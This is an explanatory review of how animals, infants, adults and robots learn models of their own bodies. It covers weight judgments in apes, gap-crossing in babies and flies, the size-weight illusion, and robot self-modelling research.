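A sudden change in weight would be more informative, and something close to that happens to a mother whenever an infant climbs on her. Chappell and colleagues report an earlier finding that female orangutans that had given birth chose larger supports than other orangutans did, whether or not an infant was clinging to them. If they were adding the infant's weight to their own, we would expect their choice to depend on whether they were carrying it. The preference looks more like a general caution that comes with motherhood.

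Gorillas vary more in size. For *The locomotor ecology of wild western lowland gorillas*, King, Chappell and colleagues (2025) followed seven of them for a year in Gabon, from a juvenile of about 30 kg to a silverback (a mature male) of about 170 kg, and recorded what each was doing every minute. The silverback did 2% of his movement in trees more than 20 m up, compared with 7% for the group of adult females and a young male, and 13% for the two youngest. The youngest gorillas used supports up to 10 cm thick about twice as often as the silverback did. But gorillas of all sizes used similar numbers and types of supports. Even the larger animals used thin supports to cross gaps, probably because thick ones rarely reach far enough.

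The silverback may stay low because he knows how heavy he is, but he may also be guarding the group or avoiding a tiring climb. King and colleagues warn that they had only one silverback, and there are especially few observations of him crossing gaps. He leapt across 40% of the time and rode a branch 60% of the time, which works out to two leaps and three rides based on the totals they give.

The females and the young male bridged more than half of their gaps, stretching across and moving their weight over slowly. This lets a gorilla test whether the new branch will hold while the old one still carries most of the load, as a person might test ice with one foot.

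An ape has to choose a branch to reach for before it can feel it, so touch can't explain everything. But the ape can use sight to narrow the choice by thickness, test the branch by touch, and get better at both with practice as its body grows. This leaves little in the field studies that only a self-model could explain. The studies weren't designed to look for one, though, and no ape in them was given a load it hadn't carried before or shown another ape breaking a branch.

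### Chimpanzees and weight

Povinelli later became the leading sceptic about whether apes understand weight at all. His book *World without weight* (2012) reports more than thirty experiments with seven chimpanzees and concludes that chimpanzees don't have anything like the everyday human idea of weight.

According to *In Search of Balance*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner's detailed review of the book, the chimpanzees learned to sort objects by how hard they were to lift, though this usually took them between 390 and 1,562 attempts, and one hadn't managed it after 2,422. They adjusted their effort before lifting, so when an experimenter secretly made a familiar object lighter, they raised it too fast. When colour indicated weight, three eventually learned to sort new objects by colour without lifting them.

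The animals did badly when they had to apply this knowledge to a new task. In one experiment, they learned the weights of some objects by playing with them, but showed no sign of using what they had learned when they had to sort the objects.

Another experiment tested something close to the ice argument. The chimpanzees watched three people struggle to push and pull a heavy box across the floor. The animals then chose between boxes with food on top, and had to move the one they chose to get the food. All but one chose the heavy box on their first try, though an animal that could reason "they could hardly move it, so I won't be able to" should have left it alone.

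Buckner points out that the chimpanzees may have taken the demonstration for a fight over something valuable, and picked the box because three people seemed to want it so much. They hooted and hollered throughout the demonstration, which lasted several minutes.

A similar dispute concerns a balance beam. In a 2008 study that Buckner discusses, Hanus and Call hid food in one of two cups on a beam, and chimpanzees chose the cup that sank. The chimpanzees showed no such preference when an experimenter pushed a cup down by hand, which suggests that they connected the sinking with the food's weight. Povinelli thought they might only be searching below the point where things fall. He put a grape in one cup and a lead weight in the other, and his chimpanzees kept choosing the lower cup for 16 trials, although it never held the grape. Buckner replies that Povinelli's chimpanzees had only ever met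 one object at a time. An animal that understood weight but assumed there was still only one object would also have chosen the lower cup.

Buckner's larger complaint is that Povinelli counts an animal as understanding weight only if it has a fully general concept that it can apply to any problem, however different the problem looks. Buckner says that Povinelli's opponents never claimed chimpanzees have such a concept, and that people don't fully meet this standard either. Even good undergraduates make mistakes in simple algebra when the spacing between the symbols changes. He also notes that the seven chimpanzees grew up together without adults, in concrete and chain-link enclosures, so they may not be typical.

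Povinelli has since come to doubt that experiments of this kind can settle the matter. Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, argues that any animal with a concept of weight must also have representations built from what it can see and feel, and that these are enough to explain every result so far, so the concept adds nothing to the explanation. Barker and Povinelli (2019), in *Anthropomorphomania*, class weight with time, ghosts and God as ideas that only humans reason with.

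The ice argument requires much less than this, only a rough comparison with an animal that got across. A chimpanzee with no general concept of weight might be able to make that comparison. The heavy-box experiment suggests that it might not, but one noisy demonstration to seven chimpanzees is weak evidence.

These findings are a bigger problem for the clambering hypothesis. According to that hypothesis, apes came to understand that their own weight can break boughs, but according to the later work, apes don't think about weight at all. Both could be true if an ape's understanding is practical and limited to its own body, something like "when I go out there, it drops". That would be enough for clambering, but it wouldn't help the ape learn from seeing a different animal fall, because it doesn't include what the two animals have in common.

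### When the body is in the way

Some experiments test directly whether an animal takes its own body into account. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, had Asian elephants stand on a mat, pick up a stick and hand it to a person. In the test trials, a rope attached the stick to the mat, so an elephant had to step off the mat before it could hand over the stick. The elephants stepped off more often in these trials than when the stick was loose.

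An advantage of the task is that an animal doesn't have to understand mirrors or care about a spot of paint. But an animal can also pass without much of a self-model. An elephant could pull the stick, feel it resist, and shift about until the stick came free. Stepping off before the first pull would be better evidence of a self-model, because the elephant would then have predicted the effect of its weight.

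In *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle* (Lenkei et al., 2021), dogs had to give their owners an object that was attached either to the mat under their feet or to the ground. The object resisted in both cases, but getting off the mat helped only when the object was attached to it. The dogs left the mat more often, and sooner, in that case, so they weren't just moving away whenever an object wouldn't move. A mat that pulls at an animal's paws might still prompt it to step off, and experimenters need to rule this out before they credit the animal with insight.

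Dogs do well on tests in which their own body is the obstacle, though they are generally thought to fail the mirror test. Vanhooland and colleagues looked for a connection between the two tests in 15 chimpanzees and 11 gorillas at a Dutch zoo. They gave the apes small mirrors to handle, then a box task in which an ape's own weight got in the way. If both tests draw on one representation of the body that evolved for clambering, the chimpanzees that did well with the mirrors should also have done well with the box.

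Researchers found no correlation between mirror self-recognition and performance on the box task. Only some chimpanzees and no gorillas showed signs of recognizing themselves, but the two species did equally well on the box task. The study tested so few animals that it could easily have missed a modest correlation. Still, the gorillas' results suggest that the mirror test doesn't measure everything an animal knows about its body, which fits the idea that self-models have separate parts.

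### Openings and gaps

A dog that wants to get through a fence has to judge whether it will fit, like the walkers who turned their shoulders in narrow doorways. In *That dog won't fit* (2020), Lenkei and colleagues let dogs approach openings of different sizes in a barrier. The dogs were slower to approach an opening that was too small for them than one they could fit through, so they seem to have judged the opening before touching it.

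Vanhooland and colleagues list cats, rats, ferrets, hooded crows and snakes among the other animals that researchers have tested for awareness of body size or of the body as an obstacle. Correctly judging whether it can fit through an opening doesn't show that an animal has a stored sense of its own size. A dog could compare the opening with its eye height, as people apparently do, and might have learned which openings are too small by getting stuck as a puppy.

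The fruit fly is a harder case to dismiss. A walking fly can cross a gap by stretching over it and climbing across, if the gap isn't too wide. The widest gap it can cross depends on its size, and adult flies of the same species differ in size, partly because some were better fed as larvae. A single inborn limit would therefore be wrong for many of them.

*Drosophila Acquires a Long-Lasting Body-Size Memory from Visual Feedback* (Krause et al., 2019) showed that flies learn their own size. Flies raised in the dark kept trying to cross gaps that were far too wide for them. After walking around in the light, they stopped attempting those gaps, and the effect lasted. To learn their size, they needed to see nearby objects shift across the eye as they walked past. A larger fly takes longer steps, so each step shifts the scene further.

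The fly learns about its body while doing one thing and uses that knowledge to decide about another, so it doesn't have to learn by falling into gaps. Such a transfer is good evidence of a self-model, although the fly's may contain only one quantity and serve only one decision.

Flying bumblebees have a similar problem, since workers from one nest can differ a lot in size. In *Bumblebees perceive the spatial layout of their environment in relation to their body size and form to minimize inflight collisions*, Ravi and colleagues (2020) flew bees down a tunnel blocked by a wall with a gap in it. When the gap was narrow, a bee swung from side to side in front of it, apparently to get a better look. If the gap was narrower than its wingspan, the bee turned and flew through sideways, which works because a bee is shorter from head to tail than from wingtip to wingtip.

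The bee's behaviour depends on its size and on which orientation makes it narrower, but it could still be following a rule that links the look of the gap to a turn of the body. Unlike the experiment with flies, this one doesn't show where such a rule came from, so it is less clear that anything inside the bee works as a description of the bee.

If predicting what its body can do shows that an animal has a higher kind of self, then there is a strong case that fruit flies have one. De Waal would have no problem with that, since in his view every animal needs some concept of itself, and self-awareness develops in layers, with no species entirely without it. But "concept" then covers very different abilities, from an ape using sunglasses as a mirror to inspect its teeth to an insect sensing its own reach.

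An animal doesn't seem to need a large brain, a heavy body or any concept of itself to know its size well enough to refuse a gap it can't cross. Povinelli and Cant could answer that the fly only adjusts to the gap, whereas an orangutan uses its weight to change the tree. That difference is real, but it concerns what each animal does with the knowledge of its body.

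## How do people learn what their bodies can do?

People seem to learn what their bodies can do one kind of action at a time. A fruit fly can learn its size by walking around in the light and then use it to decide not to cross a gap, but experiments with babies suggest that people don't have one general model of their body that they use for everything they do. What a baby learns about its limits while sitting is little help when it starts to crawl, and it has to learn them again when it starts to walk. Adults do better, but they still misjudge whether they can fit through doorways after putting on a backpack, and they can have two conflicting estimates of the same weight.

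### Babies at the edge of a gap

The psychologist Karen Adolph (2000), in *Specificity of Learning*, tested 19 nine-month-old babies at the edge of a gap 76 cm deep and up to 90 cm wide, once sitting and once on their hands and knees. On average they had 104 days of experience sitting but only 45 crawling. Their parents coaxed them to reach for a toy across the gap. There was no safety glass, so an experimenter had to catch the babies who fell.

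Adolph first found the widest gap that each baby could manage on at least two thirds of its tries, which averaged 26.6 cm for sitting and 10.1 cm for crawling. When she then offered wider gaps, a baby that tried to reach across one 12 cm beyond its limit almost always fell, in either posture. On trials with gaps that were too wide, the babies fell only 19% of the time when sitting, because they usually refused to try, but 61% of the time when crawling. Six of the babies never refused a gap while crawling, even at 90 cm, although they judged gaps well when sitting.

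The babies didn't learn from falling either. When a baby fell on its first attempt at a gap, Adolph offered it the same gap again, and 88% of the time the baby tried again. When she repeated the experiment with 17 other babies and better equipment, eight of them crawled into the 90 cm gap but refused it when sitting.

Adolph explains these results by proposing that babies have to learn separately in each posture how far they can lean before they tip over. A sitting baby sways about its hips and a crawling baby about its wrists, and each posture uses different muscles to pull the body back and gives a different view of the ground. The results are hard to explain by a fear of heights, a memory of falling, or knowledge that empty space can't hold them up, because any of these should have made the babies just as careful on their hands and knees.

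A baby that has a general model of its body but doesn't yet know how strong its arms are might make mistakes near the limit of what it can cross. That would hardly explain mistakes at the 90 cm gap, which no baby could crawl across however strong its arms were. The other 13 babies in the first experiment did have some idea that crawling was harder, since they refused gaps of 14 to 32 cm more often when crawling than when sitting, but they still didn't refuse nearly often enough.

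### Slopes and lead weights

Adolph had earlier followed babies from their first week of crawling until several weeks after they began to walk, testing them on a walkway that she could tilt by up to 36°. New crawlers plunged headfirst down slopes far too steep for them. After some weeks they crawled down the safe slopes and slid down or avoided the others. When they began to walk, they walked straight over the edge of the same steep slopes. Some refused a 36° slope on their hands and knees, then tried to walk down it moments later. They took as long to become careful when walking as they had when crawling.

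Within one posture, though, babies could judge slopes they had never tried. Adolph compared the babies she tested repeatedly with others who had crawled and walked for as long but hadn't practised on her slopes, and both groups behaved much the same. None of them had been on slopes outside the laboratory. Ordinary crawling on flat floors had apparently taught them enough to tell which slopes they could crawl down.

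Toddlers with walking experience could also allow for a change in their bodies. In one experiment, they wore shoulder packs weighted with either feathers or lead (Adolph, 2008, *Learning to Move*). The lead reduced the steepest slope they could walk down by 4 to 5°, and they adjusted their judgments of slopes to match. A toddler who would walk down a 20° slope with the feathers might try nothing steeper than 16° with the lead. A toddler following a fixed rule about steepness would have kept trying the 20° slope.

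This is the best evidence that infants take their own weight into account. But a toddler can pass this test by feeling the load pull while standing at the top, much as an animal can test ice with one foot. The toddler doesn't have to remember its weight or work out what the lead will do.

Cole and Adolph (2023) argue in *Learning to Move in a Changing Body in a Changing World* that babies don't learn fixed facts about their bodies, because such facts would soon be wrong. Babies grow in bursts of 0.5 to 2 cm in a day, then may not grow again for weeks. Wearing a bulky cloth diaper also makes toddlers walk as if they had eight weeks less practice.

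Adolph thinks babies learn how to find out what they can do by looking, leaning and feeling the ground. She calls this "learning to learn", a phrase she borrows from the psychologist Harry Harlow. A baby can use this method to judge whether it can manage a new slope, but only in a posture it has practised and only if it can feel the slope before committing itself. The animal at the lake needs knowledge of itself that doesn't depend on such contact, because it has to know how heavy it is before it puts any weight on the ice.

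### Will it hold?

Slopes and gaps mostly test balance. A handrail is closer to the question about the ice, because it is useful only if it will bear some of a child's weight.

Science News' *Toddlers ride rail to tool use* reports that Sarah Berger and Adolph had 48 children aged 16 months walk along a wooden board between two platforms. On boards at least 36 cm wide, the children always set off, and they rarely touched the handrail if there was one. Adolph reports that experienced walkers crossed narrow boards only if they had a sturdy wooden rail to hold. In a later experiment, some of the rails were rubber and sagged to the floor under a child's full weight. The children were less willing to cross narrow boards with these rails, so they weren't simply treating anything shaped like a handrail as a support.

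To Adolph's surprise, a wobbly rail was still better than none. Most of the children found ways to cross with it, such as leaning back and pulling on it like a windsurfer. The problem was new to them, so they must have worked out what the rail could do for them as well as what it couldn't.

They probably didn't do this by sight alone. In *Gut estimates*, Franchak and Adolph (2013) doubt that people can see how far a surface will give under a force they haven't applied yet, though people can feel this by pressing. A toddler can tug a handrail while still standing on the platform, which is a small trial but safer than crossing to find out.

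Children can be slow to learn from a surface's appearance that it won't hold them. For *Learning from falling* (2006), researchers had adults and children aged 15 to 39 months walk into a pit of soft foam marked with distinctive patterns. Everyone fell the first time. Adults typically learned to avoid the pit after one fall, and so did some children, more of them at the older ages. But every age group of children included some who needed several falls. These children had seen the surface and felt it give way under them, but still didn't use its appearance to predict that it would give way again. They would presumably have learned even less from watching someone else fall.

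Some of the children may have expected to fall and not cared, since foam is soft. Fourteen-month-olds fall about 15 times an hour, usually without hurting themselves. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes an experiment by Franchak and Adolph in which 17-month-olds had to judge whether they could fit through an opening. When the only risk was getting stuck, they got stuck on over 80% of trials. Franchak and Adolph compared them with children who risked falling off a table, and concluded that babies' choices depend on the danger as well as on whether they think they'll succeed. A child's willingness to try something is therefore an unreliable measure of what the child predicts. This is less of a problem for the gap experiments, because the same babies refused when they were sitting.

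### Adults in altered bodies

Adults already know how to sit, crawl and walk, so they are better subjects for testing whether people can allow for a change in their bodies before trying anything. One such test is to strap a pack to an adult and see whether she adjusts before the first gap.

Adults only partly account for changes in their body size when judging what they can do. *Effectiveness of adults’ spontaneous exploration while perceiving affordances for squeezing through doorways* (Labinger, Monson and Franchak, 2018) reviews experiments in which people wearing a backpack judged the narrowest doorway they could squeeze through. Their judgments were off by 6 to 8 cm. The pack was 12 cm deep, so they may have allowed for some of its depth. Walking around the room in it didn't help. Their errors shrank to 2 or 3 cm only after they practiced squeezing through doorways, and the practice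 had to include both successes and failures.

Labinger and colleagues let 90 students look at the backpack and handle it before putting it on. Those who were free to practise tended, sensibly, to do so at doorways near their limit, but they didn't practise well enough to correct their judgements fully.

Other changes to the body are easier to adjust to. People wearing platform shoes don't have to try any seats to learn which ones they can still sit on. They only have to sway a little as they stand, presumably because swaying changes what they see in a way that depends on their height. People have no similar way to learn how far their chests will compress in a doorway.

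The shoes also provide evidence against a general model. Labinger and colleagues report that people's judgements of which seats they could use didn't depend on their estimates of the shoes' height, as they should have if people had worked out one from the other. Similarly, people got better at judging how far they could reach with a stick while their estimates of its length stayed the same. They seem to have learned directly what they could do, without calculating it from a measurement.

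Slow changes give people more time to adapt. Franchak and Adolph tested 11 pregnant women, most of them once a month. Between visits, the women typically gained 1.8 kg and 3.6 cm around the belly. On average, they would attempt doorways as narrow as 25.6 cm and could fit through doorways as narrow as 26.7 cm, so their judgements were about as accurate as other adults'. However, they walked up to doorways more than 60 times in a typical session, so they could have learned some of this during it. Franchak and Adolph also strapped a false belly onto people who weren't pregnant, whose judgements were grossly inaccurate until they had tried a doorway or two.

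### Toddlers and tiny chairs

Children sometimes ignore their own size altogether. In 2004, Judy DeLoache, David Uttal and Karl Rosengren described "scale errors", in which a toddler seriously tries to sit on a doll-sized chair, ride down a miniature slide or squeeze into a toy car. The children had first played with larger versions of the same things. According to *Understanding Why Children Commit Scale Errors*, about half of the children they tested, who were 18 to 30 months old, did this at least once. Toddlers also do it at home and in preschool.

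Children who make scale errors aren't just pretending. *The Relationship Between Children's Scale Error Production and Play Patterns* notes that they don't give the knowing smile that goes with pretence.

DeLoache and her colleagues suggested that seeing a chair calls up a plan for sitting, which the chair's actual size then fails to stop. *3-Year-Old Children Selectively Generalize Object Functions Following a Demonstration* adds that people identify objects and control their movements through partly separate visual pathways, which toddlers may not combine properly. Toddlers may also be bad at stopping themselves. A rival explanation is that they don't yet have a good concept of size.

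Children make scale errors most often at around age two. If these errors came only from a poor grasp of size, we would expect the youngest children to make the most. Younger children may make fewer because seeing a chair doesn't yet prompt such a strong plan to sit.

If DeLoache and her colleagues are right, a toddler can have an accurate model of its own size and still not use it. Similarly, an animal might know that it is too heavy for the ice but still walk onto the ice because seeing a flat surface triggers walking.

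### Two estimates of one weight

Adults can also act on one estimate while believing another. If someone lifts a small box and a large box of equal weight, the small one feels heavier, which is known as the size-weight illusion. In 2000, Randall Flanagan and Michael Beltzner had people lift two such objects repeatedly and measured the force of their fingertips. At first, people used too much force on the large object and too little on the small one. They soon learned to use the same force on both, but they kept saying that the small one was heavier.

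*Lifting without Seeing* found the same with three cubes of different sizes but identical mass. People corrected the force they used within a few lifts, but the illusion did not weaken.

After a few lifts, a person stops pulling too gently on the small box, but it still feels heavy. This is a problem for the sensorimotor mismatch theory, which says the box feels heavy because it rises more slowly than she expected. *Mass Is All That Matters in the Size–Weight Illusion* adds to the problem by reporting that when people pushed objects instead of lifting them, the illusion was about as strong, even though they didn't learn to correct their force. *New evidence for the sensorimotor mismatch theory of weight perception* defends the theory, so the question is still open.

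The size-weight illusion also doesn't simply follow what people consciously expect. In *Size Matters*, Buckingham and Goodale (2013) used metal and polystyrene cubes that all had the same mass. People expected the metal to be denser, but their illusions didn't reflect how heavy they expected each cube to be. Some kind of expectation seems to matter, though, because *Dynamic size-weight changes after object lifting reduce the size-weight illusion* (van Polanen and Davare, 2019) reports that the illusion almost disappeared when virtual reality was used to change an object's size and weight at the same moment.

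Whatever causes it, one person has two models of the same box. She uses one to set how hard she pulls and the other to judge whether the box is heavier than another, and the two models give different answers. Both are models by Minsky's definition, since she uses each to answer questions about the box.

These experiments concern the boxes people lift, but a person could likewise have two models of her own body. Asking her what she can do would then reveal only one of them, and watching her move might reveal only the other. An experimenter who wants to know whether she has a model of her own weight therefore has to specify which action or answer that model is supposed to guide.

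### Aiming too high

Adults' models of themselves can also go out of date. *In the Elderly, Failure to Update Internal Models Leads to Over-Optimistic Predictions* reports an experiment in which older adults overestimated the highest bar they could step over by 10 cm on average. They would probably have knocked the bar off or fallen if the experimenters hadn't stopped them. They also overestimated how steep a slope they could stand on. Young adults underestimated how high a bar they could step over.

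People are usually safer underestimating what their bodies can do than overestimating it. A person who steps over a bar with room to spare wastes little effort. Older people may lose this safety margin because their strength declines while their estimate of it stays the same.

It's less clear how many falls this causes. *Consistency and test–retest reliability of stepping tests* reports that about 30% of older adults fall at least once a year, and cites evidence that people who misjudge their physical ability may be more likely to fall. People who overestimate themselves may take too many risks. An overly cautious self-model may also lead to falls, because people who underestimate themselves may move less and grow weaker.

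Children also overestimate themselves. *Young children's overestimation of performance* cites research by Jodie Plumert suggesting that children who overestimate their physical ability more may have more accidents. The paper also suggests that overestimation could be useful, because children start out bad at most things and might give up before improving if they knew how bad they were. Overestimation helps in this way only when the consequences of failure are minor.

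In a more recent study, *The interplay of actual and perceived motor competencies, physical activity and well-being*, 11% of the children had poor motor skills but rated themselves highly. They also took part in little organized sport, so their optimism didn't seem to lead to much practice. However, the children were rating their general ability, and a child who thinks she is good at climbing may still judge a particular branch correctly.

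### From the floor to the ice

Practice prepares people well for new versions of an action they already know. A baby that has crawled only on floors can judge a slope, and a toddler can adjust to the weight of a lead pack it has never worn. In these cases the child feels itself begin to tip, or a rail begin to sag, in time to pull back.

Thin ice may give less warning. Ordinary floors don't break, so someone who has walked every day for forty years has had almost no practice at judging when a surface will. She may have excellent balance and still have no sense of whether a sheet of ice will hold her.

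She can get round this by using a number, such as her weight. If her bathroom scales show 70 kg, that figure is the same whether she is sitting, crawling or walking, and she can compare it with the weight of somebody who has already crossed. She can also add the weight of her backpack, even if she has never worn it on ice. Babies can't do this, and the adults in the doorway experiments apparently didn't, even when they had handled the backpack. She has to stop and do the sum, and then trust the result over what she feels underfoot.

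## What do robots gain from learning a model of themselves?

A robot that learns a model of its own body can plan movements it has never made, use the same knowledge for several tasks, and make new plans when its body changes. Robots also give the clearest evidence about whether a self-model is responsible for an ability, because engineers can inspect a robot's self-model, replace part of it, or train the same robot without one. Researchers can't similarly remove a toddler's sense of its own weight to see what the toddler does without it.

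### A robot that works out its own shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that had to work out how its parts fitted together. It had eight motorized joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted.

The robot first made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. Its program then produced 15 candidate descriptions of the body, each a small physical simulation. The limbs in a candidate might form a chain or spread out like branches. The program adjusted the candidates until they tilted roughly as the real robot had.

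The robot next chose the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most. Suppose three candidates predict that lifting one leg will tilt the body by 4, 5 and 6 degrees, and that swinging another will tilt it by 2, 15 and 30 degrees. The robot would swing the second leg, because any result would count against at least one candidate, while lifting the first would hardly tell them apart. After 16 rounds, the program used its best candidate to search in simulation for a way to move forwards, and the real robot then carried out the plan.

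The researchers ran this procedure 30 times, and two simpler versions 30 times each, with the same number of physical movements and about as much computing. The robot identified the correct layout of its body in 13 runs of the full procedure, compared with 7 when it made all 16 movements at random before modelling anything, and 8 when it alternated random movements with modelling. So the improvement came from choosing informative movements.

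Then the lower part of one leg came off, and the robot repeated the process, starting from its best earlier model. Its estimate of the shortened leg's length was wrong by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm for the two random versions. The robot used the new model to plan a different gait and kept moving forwards.

The figure of 16 movements makes the method look a little better than it was. Even the best method got the body's layout wrong in more than half of its runs, and the researchers planned the walking with the model from the most successful of the 30 runs. They picked that run by how well its candidate models agreed with each other, which the robot could have checked for itself. After the damage, the robot assumed that its parts were still connected in the same way and only had to work out their sizes. It also didn't travel exactly as far as the model predicted, probably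 in part because friction is hard to simulate. Still, it tended to go forwards when it carried out 30 gaits planned in the model, but not when it tried 30 random ones.

Bongard wanted to avoid trials for much the same reason as the animal at the lake. He told Scientific American that a planetary rover can't attempt hundreds of thousands of movements after an injury, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. In a laboratory, where somebody can pick the robot up when it falls, learning directly by trial and error is more practical, and it sometimes takes only a few hours. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) lists one four-legged robot that learned this way in 80 minutes and another that took three hours, although the second could already walk when it started.

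### Practising on the model

The 2006 robot learned its shape, but its designers supplied the physics. In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson reported a self-model that a robot could use to plan several tasks, although the robot was fairly simple. In *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (2022), Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues then asked how much a self-model helps as bodies get more complicated.

Six simulated robots each moved at random while a neural network learned to predict the robot's next state from its present state and motor commands. A second program then learned to control the robot by practising entirely inside this model. For comparison, the same kind of program learned from the same amount of data taken directly from the robot, without a self-model.

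When only 1,000 recorded states were available for learning, the self-model's advantage grew with the number of degrees of freedom, the independent ways a body can move. The correlation was strong (*R*² = 0.90). Kwiatkowski and colleagues take this to suggest that complexity alone explains 90% of the improvement. A comparison of six robots can't show that, because bodies with more joints also differ from simpler ones in other ways. The result does imply that the simplest bodies gained least.

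They also tested a real robot with 12 motors, using 6,000 recorded states, and report that the self-model improved its performance by 3,000%. The percentage is so large mostly because the robot never managed to walk forwards without the self-model, which left the baseline close to zero.

 

A simulated robot learned a self-model from random movements and used it to learn first to walk and then to jump, without collecting new data about its body. The walking controller itself didn't jump, since it had been trained only to walk. The transfer from walking to jumping is good evidence that the robot has a self-model.

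The robot's model of itself also includes the floor, because it predicts how fast the body will move when the feet push against that particular floor. If someone replaced the floor with ice, the predictions would be wrong even though the body hadn't changed.

### Learning from cameras

Before the study of the six simulated robots, Lipson's group had given a robot arm a model of its whole body. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues surrounded a four-jointed arm with five depth cameras, which measure how far away things are. The arm moved at random while the cameras recorded its shape and sensors recorded its joint angles. According to Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), this took about three hours.

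The resulting neural network takes a point in space and a set of joint angles, and gives the distance from that point to the surface of the arm. A distance of zero means the arm would touch the point. This fits Minsky's definition of a model closely, because the robot can find out whether part of it would be somewhere without moving there. The model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace, or roughly a centimetre if the workspace is a metre across.

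The robot used the model for three tasks. It had to touch a 4 cm ball with any part of its body, then with the end of the arm, and then with the end of the arm while avoiding a large block. To find a pose that touched the ball, the program started with thousands of sets of joint angles and adjusted them to bring the modelled arm closer to points on the ball. To avoid the block, it checked whether the modelled arm would touch the block anywhere along the path.

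Chen and colleagues compare this to a person imagining whether she could fit through a narrow passage, which people wearing backpacks did rather badly in the doorway experiments. The arm also adapted to changes in its body. Inverse's *Mind's Eye* reports that the researchers cut the cable to one motor or attached an extra piece to the end of the arm. The robot detected that its shape no longer matched its prediction and compensated with the motors that still worked.

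In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson replaced the five depth cameras with a single ordinary one. They painted two four-jointed arms black and blue, put them against a plain background, and collected 12,000 small images of them in different poses. They used 10,000 images to build and check the models and kept the other 2,000 for testing.

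On the test images, the self-models' predictions were more accurate than those of two simple methods. One picked a training image at random, and the other picked the training image with the most similar joint angles. Because the self-models did better than the second method, they must have learned something about how the arm's shape changes between poses, beyond remembering the nearest pose the robot had already tried.

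One of the arms used its model to trace a spiral in the air and to move around obstacles. The researchers then gave it a bent part, to simulate damage from carrying too much, and retrained the model with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images. After retraining, the model's predictions matched the arm's new shape.

Other groups have extended the approach. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes a method that also uses colour images and models a robot's separate links and their surface texture. MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* describes a soft hand that has no sensors and relies on one camera to control its fingers.

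### A good picture of the wrong joints

A robot's self-model can produce accurate pictures of the robot and still be wrong about where its hand will go. Chen and Tan (2026) showed this in *Analytic Robot Self-Model* with two models of a simulated seven-jointed arm. The models differed only in the axes around which the joints turned. One used axes estimated from images, and the other used axes estimated from measured positions of the end of the arm.

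The two models produced images of similar quality, and which one scored higher depended on whether the background was black or white. But the first model's predictions of where the end of the arm was were off by 34.2 mm on average, compared with 2.5 mm for the second.

The robot couldn't have told from the models' predictions which one was more accurate. When the program looked for joint angles that would reach a target, both models predicted that the arm would stop about 0.03 mm away. When the arm moved, errors in the models made it miss by an average of 7.6 mm with the first model and 2.3 mm with the second.

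This matters for Hu and colleagues' results, because they measured their models' errors on images. They list this as a limitation.

Chen and Tan also tested a real six-jointed arm. Across 15 poses, the learned model's median error in predicting the position of the end of the arm was 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for a calibrated model based on the arm's nominal design. But the learned model didn't make the arm reach more accurately. On the 12 targets that the arm could attempt with either model, the median miss was 6.0 mm with the learned model and 4.8 mm with the nominal one. Twelve targets are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the learned model did find usable plans for two more targets than the nominal one. Still, someone who already has a decent model from the manufacturer might reasonably choose not to have the robot learn another.

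Letting the robot correct its position using a camera that tracked the end of its arm helped more, reducing the median miss with the learned model from 6.2 to 4.3 mm. This partly supports Brooks's view that a robot should look at the world instead of consulting an internal copy of it, but the robot still needed its self-model to calculate which joints to turn to make the correction.

### Simulating the surroundings too

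Alan Winfield developed the consequence engine, a design that simulates a robot together with its surroundings. Before the robot acts, the engine copies the current situation into a simulator, tries each possible next action there, and scores the results. The robot can then reject actions that end badly. Hu and colleagues cite work by Christian Blum, Winfield and Verena Hafner that used such simulations to move a robot safely through crowded surroundings.

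Suppose a robot is rolling along a corridor at 10 cm a second, and another robot a metre away is coming towards it at the same speed. The first robot simulates its options and finds that going straight on leads to a collision after five seconds, turning right leads into a wall, and turning left leads past the other robot. It turns left, without having to collide with anything to find out which way is safe.

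The simulation has to be fast. Simulating ten seconds of each of the three actions in real time would take 30 seconds, and the robot would crash long before then. To finish before the collision, the simulation would have to run more than six times as fast. The result also depends on how the other robot is simulated. If the simulated robot goes straight on but the real one swerves too, the two robots may still collide.

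In this design, engineers supply the self-model, so the robot doesn't have to learn it. The design represents the robot and its neighbours in the same simulation, as the ice argument requires. To learn from a neighbour that fell through a weak floor, the robot would also need to know how its weight compared with the neighbour's and be able to revise its model of the floor.

### Reaching a bottle and lifting it

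The arms' self-models cover shape and movement, but not strength. A robot with a model like Hu and colleagues' can predict whether its hand would reach a bottle without hitting a nearby glass, but not whether it could lift the bottle.

If the robot also knew its motors' torque and the bottle's weight, it could work out whether it could hold the bottle in a given pose before trying. Each motor in the robots' arms has a torque of 25 kg·cm. Ignoring the arm's weight, a motor like this can hold 1 kg at a horizontal distance of 25 cm from the joint, but only about 0.6 kg at 40 cm. The robot could use its model of its shape to find this distance for any pose. This reverses the ice example, because here the limit is the agent's strength and the load is an outside object.

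Hu and colleagues propose adding sensors for joint torque or motor current in future work to model soft robots, whose shape changes under a load. A robot could also use these measurements to learn how much effort different loads take.

### When a self-model isn't worth the trouble

Collecting 12,000 images means moving an arm into thousands of poses, which takes time and wears the joints. A damaged robot may not be able to make that many movements safely, even though it needs a new model most. Its model will also go out of date as its parts wear, so it has to keep checking its predictions against what its body does.

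A robot can instead adjust its behaviour directly, without working out what has happened to its body. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) notes that such methods often depend on the damaged robot still behaving somewhat like a simulation of the intact one. Self-modelling can handle much larger changes but needs a lot of data. (The same paper also describes self-modelling as relatively economical with data. Both descriptions can be right, depending on whether the alternative is a small adjustment or learning from scratch.)

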